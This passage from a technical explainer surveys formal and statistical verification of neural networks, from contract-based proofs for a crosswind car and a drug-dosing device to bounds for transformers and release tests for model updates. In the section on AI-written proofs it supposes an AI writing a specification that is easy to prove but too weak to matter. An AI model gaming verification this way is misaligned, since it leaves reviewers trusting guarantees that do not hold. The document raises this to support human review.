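The first car overshoots and leaves the road at step 5, although its network steers towards the centre at every step. The second network also cancels the car's existing sideways movement, so only the latest shift in the wind moves the car off centre.

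Some tools, including CORA and NNV, can analyse a network and its surroundings together over time. However, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that proofs made this way rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps. At ten steps per second, 300 steps cover half a minute of driving.

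### Dividing the proof in two

To cover any length of time, an engineer can split the proof at a network contract, a condition on the network's outputs that is strong enough to keep the whole system safe:

1. For every function g, if g meets the contract, the car stays on the road.
2. The trained network meets the contract.

A proof assistant handles the first statement, which involves physics and unlimited time but no weights. A verifier handles the second, which involves thousands of weights but no physics. Retraining affects only the second statement. Other changes affect the two proofs differently:

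| What changed | Verifier's proof of the contract | Proof about the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Network's weights | Redo | Keep |
| Scaling of the network's inputs | Redo | Keep |
| Strongest expected wind shift | Keep, if the contract stays the same | Redo |
| Contract made stricter | Redo | Keep |
| Contract made looser | Keep | Redo |

### The contract and the invariant for the car

The contract in Daggitt and colleagues' example applies whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. It requires

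|network output + 2 × current reading − previous reading| < 1.25

The second network in the table makes this sum exactly zero. The first breaks the contract at step 4, where the readings are −1 and 2 and the sum is −3.

The proof about the whole car uses a closed-loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every time step preserves. Here a suitable invariant is

|position + velocity + wind| < 2

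The sum inside the bars is where the car will be at the next step if the wind doesn't shift. A shift can add at most 1, so the next position is less than 3 metres from the centre and the car is still on the road.

It remains to show that the invariant holds again after the step. The old velocity plus the new wind equals the distance the car has just moved, so the new sum is

2 × new position − old position + network output

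With perfect sensors, the contract would keep this below 1.25 in size. Sensor errors can add 2 × 0.25 for the current reading and 0.25 for the previous one, which brings the limit to 2. By induction, the invariant therefore holds at every step, so the car never leaves the road.

Of the 3 metres allowed on each side of the centre line, 1 is allotted to the wind, 0.75 to the sensor, and the remaining 1.25 to the network.

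### How retraining breaks the Agda proof

Daggitt and colleagues wrote the proof about the car in Agda and used Marabou to prove the contract for a network with more than 20,000 nodes. Their tool, Vehicle, translated the contract into two Marabou queries, one for each side of the limit, and Marabou proved both in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Earlier proofs of this kind represented the network inside the proof assistant and were limited to networks of 10 or 20 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues concede that their network is far larger than this simple task needs.

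In Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues' 2025 account of *Vehicle*, the network takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, but the engineer writes the contract in metres. Vehicle converts the contract's limits, so −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 in the Marabou query. This prevents mistakes from converting them by hand, as long as the scaling formula in the specification matches the one in the car.

Agda doesn't read the network's weights. It treats the network as an unknown function and queries Vehicle to check whether that function meets the contract. Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, so running Marabou each time would be impractical. Vehicle instead keeps a proof cache, a file that records Marabou's result along with the location and hash of the ONNX file. For each query, Vehicle rehashes the ONNX file and compares the new hash with the stored one.

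If someone retrains the network and overwrites the file, the hashes no longer match and the Agda proof fails. The engineer then runs Marabou on the new weights. If Marabou proves both queries, the Agda proof succeeds again without any edits. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts that counterexample back into metres.

The cache leaves some gaps. Daggitt and colleagues warned in 2022 that somebody could edit the statement of the contract in the generated Agda file without Vehicle detecting the change. The manual section *Exporting a specification to an ITP* adds that Agda doesn't always repeat the query to Vehicle when it rechecks a file. An auditor should therefore regenerate the Agda file and force a complete recheck. Even then, Agda relies on Marabou's result without checking a proof certificate, and the proof doesn't account for rounding.

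### Four proof assistants and a drug-dosing device

The 2026 version of Vehicle also works with Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in all four systems. Each connection took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler, compared with about 60,000 for its links to training and verification tools.

Not all of the connections to theorem provers protect against retraining. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Agda and Rocq consult the proof cache, while Isabelle/HOL and Imandra take the contract as an assumption, so a proof in either of the latter two will still pass after someone replaces the network with one that breaks the contract. According to the manual, Rocq has no link to the cache either, so its behavior may depend on the version. An engineer can test for the link by changing one weight in a copy of the project and checking whether the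 proof fails.

Daggitt and colleagues also used Rocq to study a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. For safety, the drug concentration must never exceed a set limit. Unlike the car's position, the concentration changes continuously, so the proof needs exponentials and derivatives. Rocq's libraries provide these, but Agda's don't.

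The contract requires the current concentration plus the new dose's peak to stay within the limit. If the limit is 40 and the concentration is 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak. The device must also wait for each dose to peak before giving the next. Earlier doses can then only decline, so the total stays within the limit. Induction over the number of doses extends this to any length of treatment.

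The Rocq proof took about 1,200 lines, and Marabou proved the contract for a network trained on simulated data. The Rocq proof covers any patient whose absorption and elimination rates are positive and unequal. Marabou, however, needs numerical values for these rates, so it has to be rerun for a patient with different rates even if the network hasn't changed. The contract also sets no useful minimum dose. A network that never gave the drug would satisfy it, so a separate check has to establish that an updated network still treats the infection.

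### Deriving a contract from a proved controller

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant designed for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It uses differential dynamic logic, in which a program can contain differential equations as well as ordinary commands. A typical safety statement is

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run." So the statement means that if the start condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion.

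A car approaching another that drives at constant speed needs a gap of more than v²/(2B) to avoid a crash, where v is the closing speed and B is the car's strongest braking. At 20 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. Komendantskaya gives the simplest contract, which requires the network to brake at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is longer than that. This is safe but leaves the network nothing to decide.

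A control envelope is more flexible because it specifies a set of safe actions in each situation. If the controller acts every half second, a car with a gap of 55 metres is allowed to coast, because the gap will still be 45 metres at the next decision. With a gap of 45 metres it has to brake, because coasting would reduce the gap to 35 metres.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turn an envelope like this into a network contract. KeYmaera X first proves that the envelope is safe and that an invariant holds, such as the gap exceeding the stopping distance. ModelPlex, an existing method, then produces a formula for the actions the envelope allows. The contract requires the network to choose an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that any network that meets this contract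 inherits the envelope's safety for unlimited time.

Most verifiers accept only linear inequalities, so the term v² is a problem for them. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, encloses each curve between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to nnenum. This can produce false counterexamples, so N³V then checks each region with a possible counterexample against the exact formula. The network is linear within each of these regions, which keeps the check small.

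They tested the method on networks for ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each of the eight networks had 270 ReLU neurons and handled a different previous piece of advice. For intruders in level flight, N³V proved two networks safe in about 20 minutes each. It found the other six unsafe and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region where they failed, up to 49,428 for one network. In one case, a network advised a climbing aircraft to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

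The two proofs don't cover "clear of conflict" advice, and a less thorough search found counterexamples for the same two networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

After an update, the engineer can run N³V again with the same contract, but there is no equivalent of Vehicle's cache. Daggitt and colleagues note that Teuber and colleagues joined the verifier's proof to the KeYmaera X proof by hand, so a person has to confirm that both proofs still refer to the same contract and the current network.

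### Updating the model of the environment

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) introduced "verification-preserving model updates." Here "model" means a description of the environment in differential equations, together with a control program, rather than a neural network as in the preceding sections. An update changes both this description and its KeYmaera X proof, so the new description also has a valid proof.

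For example, one kind of update adds an unknown disturbance to the equations, tightens the controller's conditions to allow for it and adjusts the proof. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A third starts from recorded data and a safety rule, and derives the equations, a controller and a proof.

When engineers don't know which description is right, they can use such updates to prepare several in advance. The system then takes only actions that are safe under all of them and discards any that its observations contradict. Suppose the brakes in the earlier example might work at 100%, 80% or 50% of full strength. The car would then need 40, 50 or 80 metres to stop, so it starts by leaving 80 metres. Once it has braked and measured full strength, it can leave 40.

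Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the descriptions is accurate. They tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes the car never crashed, while it crashed 204 times with an earlier method that used a single description. The simulation used simplified time steps and safety conditions that they had translated into Python by hand, so the proof doesn't cover the program they ran.

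The guarantee holds only if at least one of the descriptions is accurate. If observations rule out every description, the published algorithm permits any action, because with no descriptions left, every action counts as "safe under all remaining descriptions". A real system should switch to a fallback, such as stopping, before that happens.

Proofs about the environment can also need maintenance when the proof software changes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes redoing the proofs for a driving controller from scratch because recent releases of KeYmaera X lacked several proof commands that the original proofs used.

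### When the physical model is wrong

One wrong assumption can be enough to send the car in the crosswind off the road. In the model, a steering command takes effect in the next step, but it might really take one step longer. A network that outputs the previous reading minus twice the current one meets the contract perfectly. With that network, the extra delay and perfect sensors, a single wind shift of 1 puts the car at positions 1, 2, 1, −3 and −7, so it leaves the road at step 5.

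Both proofs are still valid, and the hashes still match because nobody has changed the network. The fault is in the equations, so checking the network again would not reveal it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) reports a related problem, a "Model2Sim Gap" between the highway model in the proof and the simulator in which the network drove.

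ModelPlex can produce a second kind of monitor, which compares the observed motion with the equations while the system runs. In the example, it could raise an alarm at step 2, when the car is at 2 metres instead of returning to the centre. An alarm is useful only if the system still has time to respond safely. An engineer should also test the assumptions about delays, braking and sensor errors after any hardware change, even when the network stays the same.

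### When no trained network meets the contract

Contracts get stricter as the environment gets harder. If the car's sensor error doubles to 0.5 metres, it uses 1.5 metres of the budget, leaving 0.5 metres for the network. At a sensor error of two thirds of a metre, it uses the whole budget, and no network can meet the contract.

Well before that point, training may fail to produce a network that complies everywhere. Six of the eight ACAS X networks failed, and Teuber and colleagues say the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time is now the main obstacle to further case studies. They also trained a network to steer a simulated airship in gusty wind. It performed very well in tests, but N³V showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input range because it couldn't handle certain unlikely gusts.

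Vehicle can convert a contract into a penalty to minimize during training. The drug-dosing network was trained this way and passed. The penalty doesn't guarantee that a trained network will meet the contract, so the verifier still has to check it. If training keeps failing, the engineer can use N³V's list of unsafe regions to decide where a simpler, proven controller should take over. Better sensors would also help because they allow a looser contract, but the engineer would then have to redo the whole-system proof.

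A network that breaks the contract may still be safe. The violation may occur in a state the car never reaches, or the contract may demand more than safety requires. But the updated system has no safety guarantee until someone proves that the violation is harmless.

### When nobody can describe the inputs

The network in the crosswind example takes two numbers as input. A real car would use a camera, and a contract for the whole path from camera to steering would have to cover every image the camera might record when the car is, say, one metre right of centre. Nobody can precisely define that set of images, which includes scenes with rain, glare, roadworks and worn markings. Daggitt and colleagues therefore say that Vehicle cannot easily be applied to vision or language at present.

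One way around this is to treat the vision network as a sensor that estimates the car's position, and have a smaller network steer using the estimate. The proof about the car then applies if the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the car's true position. But engineers can only test the estimates' accuracy on sample images, not prove it. If the estimate is accurate enough in 99.9% of images and the car processes ten per second, the assumption fails about once every 100 seconds on average.

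Retraining the vision network can make its errors larger without changing the steering network's file, so the proof cache would still show its proofs as valid. Engineers therefore have to remeasure the vision network's errors after each update and record the 0.25-metre limit as an assumption supported by tests.

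## What can be proved about large networks

Most complete proofs about neural networks concern networks with a few hundred or a few thousand neurons. Large image classifiers and language models are harder to verify because bounds widen from layer to layer, the number of cases multiplies, and nobody can write a precise rule for open-ended text. When verification of a large network fails, the engineer needs to know which of these problems is responsible, because a different design or training method can tighten the bounds and reduce the number of cases but can't supply a missing rule.

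### Bounds that widen with depth

If bound propagation triples the width of a range at every layer, a range 0.001 wide at the input is about 531 wide after 12 layers, which is far too wide to prove anything.

The widening often comes from the method rather than the network. For example, suppose a layer turns x1 and x2 into (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2. Applying it twice gives back x1 and x2, so 12 such layers leave them unchanged. Interval arithmetic still widens both ranges by a factor of √2 at each layer, so after 12 layers they are 64 times too wide.

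This layer is orthogonal, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. That limit is 1 for 12 orthogonal layers, compared with 531,441 for 12 layers with a constant of 3 each.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) built image classifiers entirely from parts with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The classifiers use orthogonal weight matrices, and instead of convolutions they shift some features by one position horizontally or vertically. Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal, so the training program updates each matrix by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal one. After each pass over the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

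Certifying an image then takes little more computation than running the network once. For example, if a two-label classifier labels an image "cat" when its score is positive, and the score is 0.3, then no change to the image of length below 0.3 can make the score negative. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Extra depth does not weaken these certificates. On 400 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the share of images certified at length 1 rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128.

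An update can destroy this property. Deleting one of the four weights in the example layer raises the layer's constant from 1 to about 1.14, and doing so in all 12 layers raises the limit for the stack to about 5. The engineer therefore has to recompute the constants after every update.

### Cases that multiply

Sixty unstable neurons have 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of on and off. Checking them all at a billion per second would take 36 years. Like the NP-completeness result, this is a worst case, and verifiers avoid checking most of the combinations.

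Training can also make proofs easier, usually at some cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN ran out of time on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained to tolerate pixel changes of a particular size:

| Pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Images proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
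| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Widening the first network made it more accurate but reduced the number of proofs. The same may happen when an engineer replaces a network with a larger one, so it makes sense to run the verifier on an early version of the larger network before training it fully.

A very large network can still have a manageable number of cases to check if it has few inputs. The 2026 competition includes "two-level lattice" networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and specialised algorithms can verify networks of this type quickly.

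### Rules that nobody can write for text

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* why a verifier that can only run the model cannot feasibly prove claims about all texts. In the worst case, it has to try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

A verifier can do better if the set of texts has a structure it can use, such as all dates in a fixed format. Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a small language model into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states, which established methods can analyse. So far, their conversion is approximate and covers only single-layer models. It also needs a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 2.5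 billion rows.

These methods address only the set of inputs, so the condition on the output is still missing. Precise output conditions exist only for narrow tasks, such as choosing one of four answers or the correct closing bracket.

### The largest networks verified so far

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt image classifier | 2 billion | ImageNet test images, with changes of length up to 36/255 | Correct label proved for 41.2% of images |
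| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Chosen images, with between one and all 150,528 input values varying | α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | CIFAR-10 images, with each pixel changing by up to 1/255 | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Boxes of five flight measurements | Three tools settled all 186 questions |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state of a control system within its limits | Six proofs and six counterexamples |

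The largest network has one of the weakest guarantees. A change of length 36/255 could alter one colour value by 36 on a scale of 0 to 255. Spread evenly over as many values as VGG-16 reads, it would alter each by less than 0.1 on that scale. A slightly different camera angle would change the picture far more. The cersyve proofs are for networks about a million times smaller, but they cover every input the network could receive.

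Extra parameters have also brought only modest gains. Hu and colleagues compare their 2-billion-parameter network with an earlier 86-million-parameter one, which had a certified share of 37.6%, or 40.7% with artificial training images added. At length 1, the large network's share falls to 22.4%. A claim to have verified a model with two billion parameters is therefore useful only if it includes the property, the size of the input region and the share of cases proved.

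### Why attention is hard to bound

Language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get a score for each. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax and uses the weights to average the values. For images, the tokens are small patches instead of words.

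Several steps cause trouble for a verifier:

- **Scores multiply two varying numbers.** Linear bounds handle a fixed weight times a varying input. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input. If both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, the product is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.
- **Softmax links all the tokens.** The weights must add up to 1, so raising one score lowers every other token's weight. There are also no on and off states to split into cases.
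- **Averaging multiplies again.** Each weight varies, and so does the value it multiplies.
- **Normalisation divides by a varying number.** Most transformers rescale each layer's values by their standard deviation, which depends on the input.

The competition's vision transformers were shallow and narrow, and used a simpler kind of normalisation than usual, because larger models would have been too hard to verify.

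*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 2 and 4, and e raised to each token's score lies between 1 and 3. Softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all three to get that token's weight. The task is to find the smallest possible weighted average of the values.

A crude method bounds each weight separately. No weight can be below 1/7, so the average is at least (1 + 2 + 4)/7 = 1. This bound is too low because three weights of 1/7 don't add up to 1.

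The exact method uses two facts. When only one score changes, the average moves steadily in one direction, so the minimum has every score at one end of its range. To make the average small, the tokens with the smallest values should have high scores and the rest low scores. After sorting the values, only the dividing point is unknown:

| Tokens with high scores | Average |
|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33 |
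| Value 1 | (3 + 2 + 4)/5 = 1.80 |
| Values 1 and 2 | (3 + 6 + 4)/7 = 1.86 |
| All three | (3 + 6 + 12)/9 = 2.33 |

The minimum is 1.8, which is enough to prove a rule such as "the average stays above 1.5". With 60 tokens, the method compares 61 candidates instead of about 10¹⁸.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this calculation to a verifier based on linear bounds and tested it on small attention networks. The percentages in the table are out of the correctly classified images, except in the last row, where they are out of all test images.

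| Task | Largest pixel change | Certified before | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing, with a full transformer block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The gains are large, but even tiny transformers remain hard to verify, as the last two rows show. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can give a better bound using only the separate range of each score, so further progress has to use the links between scores. In the example, if the three scores always rose and fell together, the weights would stay equal and the average would always be 2.33, but a verifier that uses only their separate ranges can't rule out an average of 1.8.

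### A verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

Researchers can try to verify a small set of a language model's parts that carries out one task, rather than the whole model. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, such a set is called a circuit. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved four properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit chooses a closing quotation mark, single or double, to match the opening one.

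Somani first searched for an existing circuit that was both small and exact, but didn't find one. The best candidate for quotation marks had 17 connections and got one of 512 new prompts wrong. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit got all 512 right only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

So Somani built a circuit that a solver could check:

1. Train a model with simpler replacements for softmax and for the activation function, both made of straight-line pieces.
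2. Remove all 25 normalisation steps and fine-tune the model to compensate. Its prediction loss rose by only 0.0087, from 3.197 to 3.206.
3. Replace two attention heads with short programs that select tokens by their identity and position, which eliminates the products of queries and keys.
4. Freeze all the other weights and retrain only the parts that carry information into and out of the programs.
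5. Search again for the smallest exact circuit. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left three connections.

For 1,280 listed prompts, the solver then proved that:

- the circuit chooses the same mark as a simple reference program
- changing irrelevant text in the prompt doesn't change the choice
- each connection matters, because removing it changes the choice for 640 of the prompts
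- the choice stays the same if every number entering the final step changes by up to 0.01.

Running the circuit 1,280 times is enough to check its choices, but the last property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many changes. The limit for a safe change is the correct mark's lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights. If the lead is 0.5 and the differences add up to 20, any change below 0.025 is safe. The smallest limit for any prompt was 0.015.

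The four proofs took 67 seconds in total. An earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds to build the problem for a single prompt, so building it for all 1,280 prompts would take about a week.

The proof applies to a part that Somani constructed, not to the mechanism in the original model. It covers only the listed prompts, and Somani published a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The full model also has another way to reach the answer, since it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly when both original heads were removed, before the programs were inserted.

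In one of the failed attempts, Somani retrained the whole model around the programs. The model gave correct answers again, but removing both programs no longer changed its answers, so it had stopped relying on the programs. After updating a model that contains a verified circuit, an engineer should therefore check that disabling the circuit still changes the model's behaviour.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

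A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to avoid checking every input. Suppose a small transformer has to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 17 million possible inputs. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can check those two steps instead. The last number determines the query, so for each possible last number and each pair of numbers, the proof checks that the larger of the pair gets a sufficiently higher attention score. That takes about 130,000 comparisons, plus some to confirm that the copying works.

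A shorter proof assumes the worst case at each step, so it may guarantee an accuracy well below the real one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied this trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers from 151 training runs, all of which had learned to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to need a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. It looks like noise and may do little in practice, but a proof has to allow for its worst possible effect, and these allowances add up.

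These results are encouraging for updates because the same proof strategies worked across separately trained networks. An engineer could rerun a strategy on the new weights without finding a new explanation. If retraining has changed the mechanism, the guarantee will be weak but still true. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI models now write proofs in research mathematics that proof assistants check line by line. This should reduce the human work needed for several jobs in neural network verification. An AI model could prove the missing theorem that a certificate checker never accepts a false proof, or write the 1,200 lines of Rocq about a drug-dosing device. It could also repair old proofs that break when the proof software is updated, and suggest explanations for compact proofs. AI models can write verifiers too, as Vibecheck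 showed.

Even for the small ACAS Xu networks, Marabou's certificates ran to hundreds of thousands of lists of multipliers. They are long because the networks have many cases, so writing them faster would not shorten them. A cleverer argument can sometimes shorten a certificate, but some true rules probably have no short proof. A proof about a large model's behaviour also usually has to take every weight into account. Two billion weights stored as 32-bit numbers fill 8 gigabytes, and proof assistants calculate thousands of times more slowly than ordinary programs.

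A proof assistant also does not check that the specification is the right one. If an AI model writes both the specification and the proof, it may produce a specification that is easy to prove but too weak to matter. The kernel can check the proof, but a person still has to read the specification.

### Bounding the chance of a harmful reply

When engineers can't prove that a language model never does something, they can try to bound how often it does. Language models sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply on one run and a harmful reply on another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability p of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A separate judge, which may be a list of banned words, a classifier or a person, decides which replies are harmful.

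The simplest approach is to generate n replies and count the harmful ones. If there are none, the standard Clopper-Pearson method gives

p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 harmless replies and 99% confidence, p is at most 0.53%. The lower bound is zero, so this result doesn't reveal whether the model can produce a harmful reply at all.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on p, the probability of a harmful reply, without sampling error. All possible replies form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the first two tokens on a path have probabilities 0.02 and 0.1, and the judge classifies the text as harmful after the second, then p is at least 0.002. Each further harmful branch adds to the bound, and leaving parts of the tree unexplored can only make it too low.

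To find harmful branches quickly, the search compares the model's internal values on harmful and harmless replies, then steers towards the harmful ones. This steering is guesswork, but a bad guess only wastes time and leaves the bound valid, because the bound uses the model's real probabilities.

A lower bound can justify blocking an update but not approving one. If the limit for release is 0.1% and the search finds harmful branches totaling 0.2%, the update fails. If the search finds nothing, there may be no harmful branches, or the search may have missed them. To approve the update, the engineer needs the upper bound from sampling.

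Both bounds apply to one prompt and one set of sampling settings. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful replies in their sample at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.) A change in temperature therefore needs the same checks as a change to the weights. The bounds also depend on the judge, and the method assumes that once text is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. A reply that states a dangerous myth and then corrects it would count as harmful if the judge flagged the myth.

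### Testing an update on each group of inputs

Statistical release tests compare the old and new versions on a sample of inputs. An average can hide damage to one language or group of customers, so Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) test each group, or slice, separately in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. The new version may perform worse than the old one by at most a small amount ε on any slice. If it fails, the old version stays in service.

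They compare three rules for deciding whether a slice passes:

- **Point estimate:** the measured loss is at most ε.
- **No harm detected:** the data do not show with confidence that the loss exceeds ε.
- **Non-inferiority:** the data show with confidence that the loss is at most ε.

A rule that approves an update when no harm is detected gets easier to pass as the evidence gets weaker, and with no data every update would pass. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the update is not worse than the old version by more than a set margin, so the old version stays in service when the evidence is weak.

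In their main simulation, each test example made the new version's score 0.2 better or 0.2 worse, and ε was 0.02. There were 512 examples per slice. On one slice the true average loss was 0.022, slightly more than the limit, while every other slice improved. The table gives the share of 20,000 trials in which each rule released this harmful update:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
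| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The number of improved examples explains the difference. A slice exactly at the limit would have about 230 improved examples out of 512, and the harmful slice had about 228 on average. With one slice, the "no harm detected" rule blocks the update only if 211 or fewer examples improve. With 32 slices, that threshold drops to 196 because avoiding false alarms requires stronger evidence from each slice. The non-inferiority rule requires at least 250 improved examples, however many slices there are.

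The harmful update was only just over the limit, and the "no harm detected" rule would block an update with a much larger loss more often. But when the true loss is 0.20, the limit is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, the rule still releases the update 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for non-inferiority.

Non-inferiority needs no correction for the number of slices. To release a harmful update by mistake, the test has to pass the slice that got worse, and the chance of that is at most 5% regardless of what happens on the others. More slices do make it harder for a good update to pass, because it has to pass on all of them. Zhang and colleagues give a number of examples per slice that is always enough:

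n = (W² / 2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

W is the width of the range of possible score differences, γ is how far the true result is inside the limit, K is the number of slices, α is the chance of releasing a harmful update and β is the chance of rejecting a good one. For scores between 0 and 1, W is 2. If the new version is really 0.01 better on every slice and ε is 0.02, γ is 0.03. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the formula gives about 20,000 examples with one slice and 35,000 per slice with 32 slices. Tests designed for a particular kind of score may need fewer.

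Testing many versions on the same data makes the test unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, they released at least one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% allowed chance of error among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team can instead use other data to choose one candidate, then test only that one. If it fails, the team needs fresh test data for the next attempt.

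More than 5% of released updates can be harmful even if a test passes at most 5% of the harmful updates it checks. Suppose a company tests 100 harmful updates and 100 good ones, and only 20% of the good ones pass because the samples are small. The company then releases about 20 good updates and as many as five harmful ones, so up to a fifth of its releases are harmful. A system that tests a long series of its own updates, such as the Statistical Gödel Machine, has to divide a fixed error allowance among all of them.

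The evidence for the method comes from simulations. On a real dataset of handwritten digits, the procedure kept the old version every time because there were too few test examples to certify a new one.

### Tests that need fewer labels, or none

Much of the cost of a release test comes from labelling examples with correct answers. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, avoids most of this cost by running the old and new versions of the network on the same unlabelled inputs. Where they agree, the update doesn't change accuracy, whatever the correct answer is. If they disagree on at most 0.8% of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.8 percentage points, so no labels are needed to show that the drop is within a one-point limit.

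When the versions disagree more often, the test labels a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, which included language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, 56% of harmless updates passed with no labels. The others needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for ordinary sampling. The operator can check the results continuously and stop at any time without invalidating them. The guarantee covers only tasks with a definite answer, such as classification, so it excludes open-ended replies that a judge has to score.

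A test can also check whether an update changed only what it was meant to. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), the developer declares before training which inputs the update should affect, for example medical questions, and publishes a hash of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. The test then measures leakage, the share of decisions on all other inputs that change. It needs no labels because it only compares the model's decisions before and after the update.

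Leakage was high in practice, with only 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by narrow LoRA updates falling inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would not have detected the changes. Training the new version to match the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts reduced leakage enough to certify a limit of 5% with a few hundred to a few thousand samples. Even an update with no leakage would need 158 unchanged decisions in a row to pass the continuous test at 95% confidence.

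No update passed for open-ended chat. Grouping the prompts differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies even when the model was unchanged, because rounding differences can change the next token. Usama and Qadir therefore limit their certificates to outputs that amount to a decision, such as a choice among fixed answers.

### How these guarantees differ from a proof over all inputs

| Evidence | What it covers | What can still go wrong |
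|---|---|---|
| Proof over an input set | Every input in the set | Inputs outside the set, or a rule that is wrong |
| Lower bound from the tree of replies | One prompt | It can show harm but not safety |
| Upper bound from sampled replies | One prompt, at a stated confidence | Other prompts, and mistakes by the judge |
| Release test | Average results on inputs like those sampled | Rare failures, deliberate attacks and changes in use |

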